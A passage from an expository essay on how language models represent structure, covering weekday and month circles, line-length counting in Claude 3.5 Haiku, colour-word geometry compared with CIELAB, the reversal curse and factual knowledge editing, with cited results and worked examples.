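If the weekday circle represents time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like late Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along curves fitted through activations match distances between the outputs those activations produce. Moving a late-layer activation smoothly along the weekday curve shifted the predictions smoothly from one day to the next.

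Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the movement near the start of Llama-3.1-8B, so that later layers still processed the result. The output changed little around each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Small nudges also had the least effect at the seven days and along lines running outwards from the centre through each day, which are the spokes of the title. Low sensitivity is usually a sign that a model produces such activations in normal use, though Gupta and colleagues say that this link needs more study. Part of the pattern also comes from the weekday names among the possible output words.

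Their tests of meaning are more convincing, and show that the model represents the time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate early–late direction, which lies off the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

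The gaps don't represent uncertainty either. When the text was "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the circle. Excerpts from web pages also left the gaps largely empty. To remove the effect of the surrounding text, Gupta and colleagues put all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the average. The activations then formed seven clusters.

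This is good evidence against an analog code for time in the weekday circle. It is weaker evidence against a map, since a map of seven towns can show which are neighbours without marking anything between them. Gupta and colleagues also note that weekdays are discrete, which makes them more likely than a continuous quantity to appear as separate points.

### Counting characters in a line

Line length is a better test, because it has many more values and the model has to compare them. Emails, legal rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will break in such a text, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the number that fit and the length of the next word. It isn't given any of these numbers, because its input is tokens with no lengths attached.

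Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, was first published in October 2025. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability. In one example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

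Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters on the line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, although a linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when only those six dimensions were changed. Removing the six dimensions mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break.

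The model can find how much room is left on a line by comparing two positions on the curve. Each of the model's attention components, or heads, scores an earlier token by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. Suppose, to simplify, that a count i lies on a circle at the angle a × i, and the line width k lies on the same circle at a × k. The score is then cos(a(i − k)), which is highest when the line is full. If the head first turns the count forward by the angle for ε characters, the score becomes cos(a(i + ε − k)), which is highest when ε characters remain (k − i = ε). The same rotation works for every line width, as long as the range of widths covers less than one turn.

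A straight axis could not produce a score that peaks when the line is nearly full, because the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing. With 150 values evenly spaced along the axis, either the activations would be very large or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this kind of rotation on the real curve. The directions for a count and the matching width had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 before the rotation, but afterward each count was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers place the remaining space and the length of the next word at right angles, which allows a flat boundary to separate words that fit from words that don't. Such a boundary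 worked fairly well on real text.

Gurnee and colleagues also used these results to predict an error. In listings of code changes, some of the counting heads attend back to the symbol "@@", where a count may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage, the heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the line break.

This is the best case so far for an exploited correspondence. The rotating heads respond to the difference between two positions, which is the kind of relation Williams's condition is about, and the model breaks lines correctly because that difference matches the space left. His worry about text statistics standing in for the world doesn't apply here, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text. Changing the rotation itself would test the correspondence more directly. The model should then break lines too early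 or too late by the same amount at every line width.

The code could also be described as discrete, because ten features reproduce the curve closely, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of one object. But the features aren't like ten separate names, because their ranges overlap and the model represents most counts by a blend of neighbouring features. The points between the features' peaks correspond to counts that occur in ordinary text, unlike the points between weekdays.

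### Why word statistics produce circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circles in static word embeddings, which have no later layers to do any sums. Their explanation starts from how often each pair of words occurs close together. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the measure is

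M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

Each entry in the table is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they appear together more often. Embedding methods in effect choose word vectors whose products reproduce this table as closely as possible. The solution comes from the table's eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by the table only stretches or shrinks it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

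Suppose that this measure depends only on the interval between two words. January and February then score the same as November and December. A small example with four seasons shows what follows. Let each season have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons on either side and 0.2 with the opposite one:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
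| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and by the spring row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The full result is (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The contrast between spring and autumn has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 for a pattern that is equal across all four seasons, and 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 for one that alternates. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates.

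| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Winter against summer | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Spring against autumn | 0.8 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The first pattern doesn't distinguish the seasons. The next two are the cosine and sine of a season's position in the year. Their eigenvalues are equal, so they place the seasons evenly on a circle. The similarities alone produce this circle, without any information about angles. The alternating pattern raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

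For the twelve months, the coordinates are waves that complete one cycle a year, two cycles a year and so on. The slowest waves are the largest, so the months lie mostly on a circle. Years don't repeat, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles, and the years form an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. Karkada and colleagues found this curve in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that the even pattern breaks down.

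For places, the waves extend over a surface. A sum of slow waves can approximate a steady slope from south to north, so a linear probe can recover latitude from them even if no single direction in the model rises steadily with latitude. This may be partly why the probes for cities failed on continents left out of the fitting, since a sum that approximates a slope over four continents may not do so over the fifth. Karkada and colleagues checked the pattern on the names of 48 American states and found that the strongest components do vary slowly across the country.

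The month circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the co-occurrence measure to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing all such sentences, but they didn't delete the sentences and retrain. The resulting 1,000-dimensional word vectors, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in order around a circle.

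The circle survives because the use of many other words varies with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Two months that occur with the same seasonal words get similar vectors, even if the months never occur together. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The effect also requires a limited number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the altered table exactly, including its zeros. With fewer, they capture only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern across the whole vocabulary outweighs changes to 144 entries.

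*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. In 371 chorales by Bach, any two major or minor chords occur together about as often as the pair produced by moving both up by the same interval, or by an inversion that swaps major and minor. The theory predicts interlocking circles of major and minor chords, and vectors learned from the chorales match the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, the corresponding patterns are waves on a sphere, which Storan and colleagues found in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined.

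### A shape's origin does not settle its use

Even if the circles only reflect word statistics in the training text, a model could still use them as a map of the year, just as someone with a copied street plan can find their way around a town they have never visited.

We can't tell from a picture of a month circle whether a model computes with it. Static embeddings contain such a circle, but the method that produces them has no later step that could use it. GPT-2 has one but can't do month arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B can do most month arithmetic, but it adds ordinary numbers and then maps the result back to the month circle. The circle may look much the same in all three.

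The shape of a curve also isn't enough to establish its origin. The curve for line length has ripples like the curve for years, but it can't come directly from word co-occurrence, because the model has to work out each count from the lengths of the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the ripples by simulating points that attract their near neighbours and repel the rest in a space with few dimensions. The mathematics resembles that of the four seasons, because in both cases similarity depends on distance and the result has to fit in a small number of dimensions.

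A model may also use a circle or curve for one operation but not another. The model can read a month from its circle and still add without using the circle, whereas the line-breaking heads compare positions on their curves directly. Of the cases here, only line breaking offers good evidence of an analog format, in which the model calculates with the layout itself. The month circle has been shown to help identify the starting month, but twelve well-separated labels could also do that.

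## Colour words and the geometry of perceived colour

A model can work out the length of a line from the text itself, but a model trained on text alone can learn about colours only from what people have written about them. Psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people, so researchers can compare the layout of colours inside a model with an independent one.

### Comparing two tables of distances

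CIELAB is a standard colour space with three coordinates: L for lightness, a for the position between green and red, and b for the position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look. The smallest difference people can notice under controlled conditions is about 2.3 units.

The vector for a colour word has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nobody can compare it with three CIELAB coordinates directly. Representational similarity analysis compares distances instead. The researcher makes one table of the distances between every two colours in CIELAB and another of the distances between the activations for their names. With 18 colours, each table contains 153 distances. Kendall's correlation then measures how well the two tables agree on which distances are larger:

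τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of comparisons that come out the same way in both tables, and D is the number that come out opposite ways. For example, if orange is closer to red than blue is in both tables, that adds one to C. A τ of 0.33 means about two-thirds of the comparisons agree. Unlike a probe, this method involves no fitting.

### The most common colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used this method to compare activations for colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB. In a survey, 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. They placed each of the 18 most common terms at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name. The table shows the best layer's results for two of the models, with the terms in template sentences such as "the skirt is red", alongside results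 for two simpler methods.

| Source of the vectors | Agreement of distances (τ) | Linear map to CIELAB (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words within three words of the term | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText, a static embedding | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |

RoBERTa reached the highest τ, 0.33, when it received the colour word alone, though results for words alone varied widely from layer to layer. τ rose with model size, from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest. But the static embedding nearly matched the large models, so most of this agreement is already present in word statistics.

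The last column comes from a linear map that predicts a chip's CIELAB coordinates. The models take only text as input, so Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by the weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it. Selectivity is the share of variance that the map explains on new chips, minus the share it explains when the chips' coordinates are shuffled.

These high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose 30 people call a chip "green" and 21 call it "blue". Its vector is then 30/51 of the vector for "green" plus 21/51 of the vector for "blue". A linear map can place the chip between typical green and typical blue even if the two vectors are arbitrary, because the survey answers already contain its position. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't control for this, since it also breaks the link between the chips' names and their colours. A better control would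 give the 18 terms random vectors. The small differences between the rows of the table suggest that random vectors would score well too.

The distances are better evidence, but they show only a coarse layout. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. Within such clusters, the order of the colours did not consistently match between the two.

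### What a correlation can hide

A much higher correlation can also hide disagreement about individual colours. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked 426 people with typical colour vision to rate how different pairs of colours looked, using a set of 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their HEX codes, which web pages use to specify colours.

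The researchers then removed the colour labels from the tables of ratings. An algorithm paired the colours in one table with those in another using only the distances between colours within each table, much as someone might align two unlabelled maps of the same towns. The matching rate is the share of colours that the algorithm paired with the same colour in the other table, which would be about 1% by chance.

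| Compared with people's ratings | Correlation | Matching rate without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

CIELAB and GPT-4 have similar correlations with people's ratings, but very different matching rates. A model could therefore differ from CIELAB in detail and still agree with people, which makes CIELAB an imperfect standard for these tests.

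The researchers examined only GPT-4's answers, so the result doesn't establish a layout in its activations. The model could also have calculated from the HEX codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. But its ratings fit people's far better than plain distances in RGB or CIELAB do, so it must have done more than measure those distances.

### Naming new colours from labelled examples

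*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a model can name new colours after seeing labelled examples. It used 367 colour names and their RGB codes, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. A prompt contained 60 to 70 examples, followed by a new code for the model to name.

GPT-3 could have memorised the codes from web pages. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated all the colours around an axis by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which changed the codes but kept the distances between colours. In a third condition, they reassigned the names at random, which also changed the distances.

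| GPT-3, share of first answers correct | True codes | Rotated codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours from anywhere in the space | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| New colours mainly from regions without examples | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The much smaller GPT-2 models did poorly throughout. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain GPT-3's success with rotated codes, and that the model must have learned the structure of colour space.

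That rules out a memorised list of codes, but the model could still find the closest code in the prompt and copy its name. This would work with rotated codes and fail with random ones, which matches the results in the table. An answer that gave only part of the name counted as correct, so a model that copied "green" for "dark green" would get the point. Patel and Pavlick say that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough, but the simple strategies they compared GPT-3 with all guessed at random.

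Copying can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3 had to produce names that weren't in the prompt. When only the exact name counted, its accuracy was still about 0.19 with true codes and nearly the same with rotated codes. But 43 of the listed names contain "dark" and 24 contain "light". A model that finds the nearest hue and adds "dark" when the code is for a darker shade is recombining reusable parts, which is closer to a sentence-like format than to a map. Scoring single-word names such as "violet" separately would help to distinguish the two explanations.

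### Colour descriptions in several languages

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the colour representations in each layer of six models with CIELAB. One dataset contained 8,521 mostly plain descriptions, such as "light blue", in ten languages. Another contained 21,364 more inventive descriptions, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages.

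Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, also compares tables of similarities. They convert each distance d to a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance, so that close pairs count for more. They then subtract the row and column averages, scale both tables to the same overall size, multiply matching entries and sum the products. The result is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

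Agreement with CIELAB ranged from about 0 to 0.2 on the two sets of descriptions and fell by about 80% towards the last layer. It was higher and persisted into later layers for 122 colours from the standard Munsell chips. Sample size explains part of this difference, since 122 randomly chosen English descriptions gave peaks of 0.20 to 0.26. Agreement between languages on the same colours ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. The next table splits the plain English descriptions by whether they contain a basic colour term, such as "red" or "brown".

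| Model | CIELAB, with a basic term (peak / last layer) | CIELAB, without one (peak / last layer) | Between languages (layer 0 / last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.66 / 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.62 / 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.62 / 0.47 |

For descriptions with a basic term, agreement with CIELAB peaks at layer 0 in the first three models and at layer 1 in Gemma. Layer 0 contains the fixed vectors for the tokens, before the model has processed anything. Later processing mostly reduces the agreement.

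Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages and only weakly related to perception. The evidence for a weak relation to CIELAB is good, but agreement between languages can't be compared fairly with agreement with CIELAB. Two languages inside one model can agree because of borrowed words, shared word pieces, or descriptions of similar length, none of which could increase agreement with CIELAB. Speakers of different languages also see much the same colours, so perception may explain some of the agreement between languages. A fairer test would measure how much of that agreement remains after removing what CIELAB predicts.

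These studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Abdou and colleagues used 18 common terms and averaged each over many sentences, while Loyola and colleagues used thousands of descriptions, including ones like "shark skin". Peak agreement was three to four times as high for descriptions with basic terms, which are closest to the earlier study's words, as for the rest. The measures also have different scales, so a τ of 0.24 and an alignment of 0.2 are not comparable.

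As with the cities, a colour layout may occupy only a small part of the activation space. Loyola and colleagues trained a linear probe on Mistral's activations that distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy, although the overall alignment was weak. However, the probe could succeed even if the activations encoded only these two categories and had no map of colours.

### A hue circle that bunches up at green

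Models that take images as well as text have more direct access to colour. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, gave three such models pictures of simple shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel used in image software. They averaged the activations for each hue and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors formed a closed loop, as expected for a circular quantity, but were unevenly spaced, with the hues people call "green" bunched together.

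The models use these vectors. When Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour's vector with another's in photographs, the models reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases. In a separate task, the models chose which of several colours was most like a target. Their confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how clearly the chosen colour's vector was the most similar to the target's, but at only 0.60 to 0.66 with distance on the colour wheel. The replacement result shows that the models use the vectors for individual colours. The confidence result concerns relations between colours, but it is only a correlation, since nobody changed the spacing of the loop to see whether confidence changed with it.

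Savietto and colleagues describe the loop as warped by colour names, though they leave open whether language causes the warping. The greens could also bunch together because the model's layout is closer to human perception than the HSV wheel is. Equal steps on the wheel don't look equally large to people, and many of the steps within green look small. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare pairs of hues that look equally different, some pairs sharing a name and others not. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) applies a related control to image encoders, testing how well they match human colour categories after accounting for distance in colour space.

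### A map of how people talk about colour

A layout can be map-like even if it reflects how people use colour words more than how colours look. Abdou and colleagues found several signs of this in text-only models. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well. Terms that often modify a noun matched it better, while appearing in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones, perhaps because people name the colours of objects more often than those of backgrounds.

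Talk about colour depends on what people see, so the layout of colours in talk overlaps with the perceptual layout, and someone who learns from talk can still acquire the perceptual one. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth showed a good understanding of which colours are similar. To find out which layout a model uses, researchers need cases where the two differ, such as white wine, which is pale yellow, or red cabbage, which is purple. If a model represents "white" in "white wine" near other whites but still answers correctly when asked which paint would match the wine, its answer must depend on something other than that layout.

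### What could anchor "red" to red

Even if the distances between colour words perfectly match the distances between colours, that can leave open which word stands for which colour. If red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a circle, a quarter turn moves every name to the next hue without changing any distance. In RGB space, a third of a turn around the line from black to white takes red (255, 0, 0) to green (0, 255, 0), green to blue and blue to red, also without changing any distance. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says GPT-3's performance suggests that its colour terms have a geometry nearly identical in structure to RGB space, but that structure alone would not distinguish red from blue.

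This is a problem for any account that makes content depend only on relations. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning arises from conceptual role, which is defined by how internal states relate to each other. They can reply that the role of "red" includes its relations to "blood" and "tomato" as well as to other colours. These relations break the symmetry of the circle, but only by adding more words, and the content of those words needs explaining too.

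Colour space is also less regular than a circle or a cube. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Such irregularities can be enough to identify colours from their relations alone, since Kawakita and colleagues' algorithm correctly matched 91.4% of 93 colours this way. However, both of the tables it matched contained colour ratings. If some other set of things had the same pattern of distances, the distances alone could not show that a table was about colours.

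A few outside links would remove the remaining symmetries. On the even circle, fixing red still allows a mirror image in which yellow and blue change places, so yellow or blue must be fixed too. In three dimensions, fixing four colours that don't lie in one plane is enough. The labelled examples provided these links for GPT-3, which named rotated colours about as well as true ones because the examples showed which rotation applied. In a vision-language model, pictures can provide the links, since a picture of a red flower produces activations that lead to the word "red".

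A text-only model has no such direct link. Web pages connect the word "red" with the code (255, 0, 0), but the code specifies red only because screens turn it into red light. The model is connected to the colour through the people who wrote the text and had seen red things. Philosophers disagree about whether such an indirect connection is enough to determine what the word represents. Their disagreement is about the representation's content and doesn't affect its format, just as a street plan is still a map after someone erases the street names.

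## Whether facts stored in the weights share a layout

Language models can state many facts that the prompt doesn't contain, such as which city a museum is in or who directed a film, so these facts must be in the weights. A probe can read rough coordinates at the name of a city, but that doesn't show how the model stores a single link, such as the one between the Louvre and Paris, or whether that link is part of a larger structure. Two of the tests based on the four towns can help. If stored facts share a layout, the model should have access to relations that its training text never stated, and changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it.

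### Learning that A is B but not that B is A

The simplest relation a text can leave unstated is the reverse of one it states. A map that shows B east of A also shows A west of B, because the same two markers show both relations. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models learn such reversals without being trained on them. They used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have read about them before. The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. They trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each fact, then asked questions in both directions.

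| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in the reverse direction, from description to name, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. A larger data set didn't help, and neither did adding celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

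Questions about real celebrities gave similar but weaker evidence, since the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The problem affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights. It isn't a general inability to reason, because models can deduce "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B".

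*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, "Mozart is a composer" doesn't imply that any given composer is Mozart. Berglund and colleagues kept their test fair by using descriptions that fit only one person.

A model's performance on reversal tasks depends heavily on how it was trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also trained models on text with the word order reversed but the names kept intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversal tasks.

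Ordinary training still produces the reversal curse in newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma-3 4B to predict the next token of new facts, and its accuracy on reversed questions was near 0%. Placing a copy of each fact with some words blanked out before the full version raised accuracy on fictional celebrities to 45.0%. BERT, an older model that learns by filling in blanks, reached 86.4%. Both scores fell to 0% when the training never blanked out the names. The remedy evidently works by training the model to predict names from descriptions, which is the same task as the reversed questions. Gemma-3 4B is small by current standards, so the result doesn't establish how the largest models handle facts they have seen in only one order.

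### Separate entries or a one-way index

The one-way retrieval seen in the reversal curse looks like the behavior of a table of cues and responses, in which "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director was Daphne Barrington" are separate entries. This is very unlike a map, but a fully sentence-like format doesn't predict it either. A system with role-filler independence and inferential promiscuity would use the same internal item for Barrington in both sentences, and should be able to answer both who directed the film and what Barrington directed.

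However, the failure may lie in how models retrieve facts rather than how they store them. A printed phone book lists the owner of each number, but it is hard to find an owner from the number alone because the entries are sorted by name. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, summarise *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) as linking the curse to a bias in how models recall facts. If that is right, a model could store a single entry connecting two things but be able to look it up from only one of them.

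Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared entry for a fact and its reverse in models that had overcome the reversal curse. They compared activations inside the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The activation for a fact was far from the activation for its reverse. They also trained a classifier on differences between activations, to test whether going from a fact to its reverse had a recognisable direction. The classifier could not reliably tell those differences from the differences between a fact and certain other facts. Both results suggest that the fact and its reverse have separate entries. But the activations came from the point where the model gives its answer, and they could differ there because one question calls for a name and the other for a description, even if both answers drew on a shared entry earlier in the network.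 The classifier would also miss any nonlinear connection.

Transformers can learn to reverse facts under simpler conditions. Wang and Sun gave each person and relation a single vector instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained models on facts in both directions for one group of people and in only one direction for another. On the missing directions, the models had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This is the average score when a correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on.

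Wang and Sun suggest that, with ordinary names, a model represents a person differently when reading the name as a subject than when predicting it as an object. This would be a failure of role-filler independence. It would also explain why the reversal curse disappears when each person has one vector, though the simpler set-up also removes other difficulties, such as overlap between similar names.

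### How to edit one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves the object, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored individual activations from a run without noise. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the name's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At this position, the feed-forward blocks mattered much more than attention.

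They proposed that a table of weights W in such a block works as a lookup store. The subject's name produces a vector k, the key, and Wk is a vector that carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first searched for a vector v that made the model answer "Paris". They then changed the weights to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C summarises the keys that normally occur in text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes by s(v − Wk), where

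s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

If s is 0, the other subject's output stays the same, and if s is 0.1, it shifts by a tenth as much as the Space Needle's. The direct effect on other subjects therefore depends on how much their keys overlap with the Space Needle's, not on what the new fact implies about them. Later layers may still compute some of the fact's consequences, because they receive the changed output for the Space Needle.

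On GPT-2 XL, this method, called rank-one editing, made the new object more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was more probable 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Each edit changed the fact in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" took two edits.

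A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to another kind of network, cites evidence that the places found by patching activations are not always the best places to edit.

The relation itself may be a reusable part. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether a relation such as "is located in" acts as a linear map from the subject's vector s to the object's vector o, so that o ≈ Ms + b with the same M and b for every subject. Such maps predicted the model's answers well for many relations. Adding only a fixed offset to s did much worse. But for the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers in more than 6% of cases, even though the model named 69 of the executives correctly.

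A linear map that works for many subjects resembles a predicate that takes many names, but a shared layout could also produce such a map, since moving a fixed distance north is the same operation from any town. Linear maps also make one-way retrieval less surprising. If the map for "is in the country of" sends both Lyon and Marseille to France, no inverse can recover the starting city. Even when an inverse exists, the model needs weights that compute it.

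### Moving the Louvre to Rome

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested thousands of edits for their effects on related facts. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand. One kind of edit they describe moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. On a map, this would also put the museum in Italy, near the Colosseum and about 1,100 km from the Eiffel Tower, whereas in a list it would change only one entry.

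The next table illustrates four of their tests with the Louvre as the example. The scores are GPT-2's average accuracies over all the edits in each test, for three editing methods: rank-one editing; MEMIT, a successor to it that can edit many facts together; and MEND, which uses a separate network to work out the weight changes.

| What should hold after the edit | Rank-one editing | MEMIT | MEND |
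|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in Italy (logical consequence) | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| The river through the Louvre's city is the Tiber (a fact about the new object) | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| The museum that holds the Mona Lisa is in Rome (another route to the subject) | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| The Louvre still opened to the public in 1793 (an unrelated fact) | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The edits spread to only a minority of the implied facts, as we would expect if the model stored them separately. But the last row doesn't fit a simple list of facts, where an edit would leave unrelated facts about the Louvre unchanged. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of rank-one editing in each of three models. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or avoided the question, so the edit had disturbed the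 related facts without updating them.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, beating rank-one editing by an average of 29 points with Llama. The model can evidently infer many of the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, so editing's poor results reflect how the edit changes the weights, not a lack of relevant knowledge.

More recent work still treats spread as something the editing method must control. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between internal vectors, which fits the formula for s. ChainEdit, a method cited in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), uses logical rules to carry an edit to related facts. If a method has to supply those rules, its success would not be evidence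 that the original facts shared a layout.

### A layout learned from separate links

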